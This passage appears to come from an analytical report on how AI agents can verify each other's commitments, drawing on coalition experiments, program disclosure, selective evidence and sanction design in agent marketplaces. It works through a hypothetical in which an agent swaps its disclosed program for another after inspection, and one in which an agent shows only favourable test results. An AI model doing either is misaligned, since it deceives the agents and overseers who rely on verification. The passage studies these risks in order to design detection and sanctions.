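A group can also learn about types from agents' choices. Ball, Sarangi and Upadhyay (2025), in *Coalitions Improve the Coordination and Provision of Public Goods*, tested this with 108 people in groups of six. Each person either kept 10 units or contributed all of them, and every contribution returned 0.3 or 0.7 of its value to each person in the group. After eight rounds, players could join a coalition at the start of each of the next 12 rounds. Its members then voted on whether to contribute, and the majority decision bound them all.

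In these later rounds, the experimenters also assigned each player a private type, which set the weight on the player's own earnings in their payoff. The remaining weight was on the earnings of the group's lowest earner. In theory, a player joins if the weight on their own earnings is no greater than the return on a contribution.

| Weight on own earnings | Prediction | Joined, return of 0.7 | Joined, return of 0.3 |
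|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | always joins | 74% | 45% |
| 0.5 | joins at 0.7 only | 81% | 58% |
| 0.8 | never joins | 61% | 38% |

The sorting was weak. Players who met the condition were about 20 percentage points more likely to join, but the most selfish type still joined about half the time. Members also learned something useful from the coalition's size. Only 12 percent voted to contribute when alone in the coalition, compared with 95 percent in coalitions of six.

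Ball and colleagues report that 94 percent of coalition members contributed, compared with 55 percent of players in the earlier rounds. This comparison overstates the effect because it leaves out the players who didn't join, of whom only 24 percent contributed. Their figures imply that the contribution rate among all players rose from 31 to about 51 percent at the low return, but only from 78 to about 80 percent at the high return. The coalition stage may not explain all of the increase, because the experiment introduced it at the same time as the assigned types, which rewarded most players for helping the lowest earner.

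This design needs the binding vote to ensure compliance, because joining only reveals something about a player's type. Among AI agents, an opposed type could join to vote against contributing, though it would need enough allies to win.

### Whether the evidence can be trusted

Language models are much harder to read than the short programs in these theorems. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that a neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, so separately trained agents may not understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical and different implementations may be incompatible. Duclaux and colleagues hope that research on the internal workings of neural networks will help, but acknowledge a gap between their toy programs and language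 models.

The program that an agent shows may also not be the one that runs. In the four-agent game, suppose an agent can swap its program after the others have read it, and they fail to notice with probability u. It earns 44 if they don't notice and 20 if they do, so swapping pays when

44u + 20(1 − u) > 32

which holds when u is greater than one half. A fine of 24 for a detected swap raises this limit to three quarters. Sanctions can therefore make up for some weakness in verification, just as verification makes sanctions more effective.

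Disclosure can also harm the agent that discloses, because once it shares its source code, others may be able to read its private information without revealing their own. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the code for an agent's strategy from the code that holds its secrets. They also suggest putting copies of the agents in a sealed box, where the copies can inspect each other fully but report only what their programs agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the box deletes everything inside it.

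*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that a party that can prove its type may do worse in some equilibria than if it had no evidence to disclose. The paper considers situations in which the other side would use the information to leave that party with no gain. For example, a company that proved the screening service was worth 3 to it might have to pay almost 3.

Agents may also choose which evidence to show. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026), a sender commits to a public test but can run more tests in private and show only some of the results. If the sender could benefit from doing so, and the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra tests the sender can run, the sender does worse than if it could commit to running only the public test. An honest agent could therefore struggle to convince others with a good test result. A marketplace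 that runs the tests itself would avoid this problem.

### Better detection or a larger sanction

Evidence that arrives only after agents have acted has no effect without a sanction. Suppose a marketplace bans 70 percent of the agents that stay out of the ten-agent project and, by mistake, 30 percent of those that join. If a ban lowers an agent's payoff by 1.04 and benefits nobody, about 69 percent of agents join, and the average payoff is −0.06.

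The marketplace can raise participation to 80 percent either by increasing the ban to 1.56 or by improving its evidence so that the chances of a ban become 80 and 20 percent. The net expected sanction is the same in both cases, but the heavier ban leaves the average payoff at −0.03, while better evidence raises it to 0.23. Improving the evidence is therefore the better choice if it costs less than 0.26 per agent.

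The next table shows how much further improvements are worth if the marketplace adjusts the ban to keep participation at 80 percent:

| Chance of a ban for staying out | Chance of a ban for taking part | Average payoff | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | −0.03 | |
| 80% | 20% | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.43 | 0.08 |

Improving detection therefore also has diminishing returns. The first improvement is worth more than three times as much as the last, so perfecting the records may not be worthwhile.

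Perfect records also do little if the available sanction is too small, for example because banned owners can return under new names. Verifying identities would then help more than improving the records, because it would allow a larger ban.
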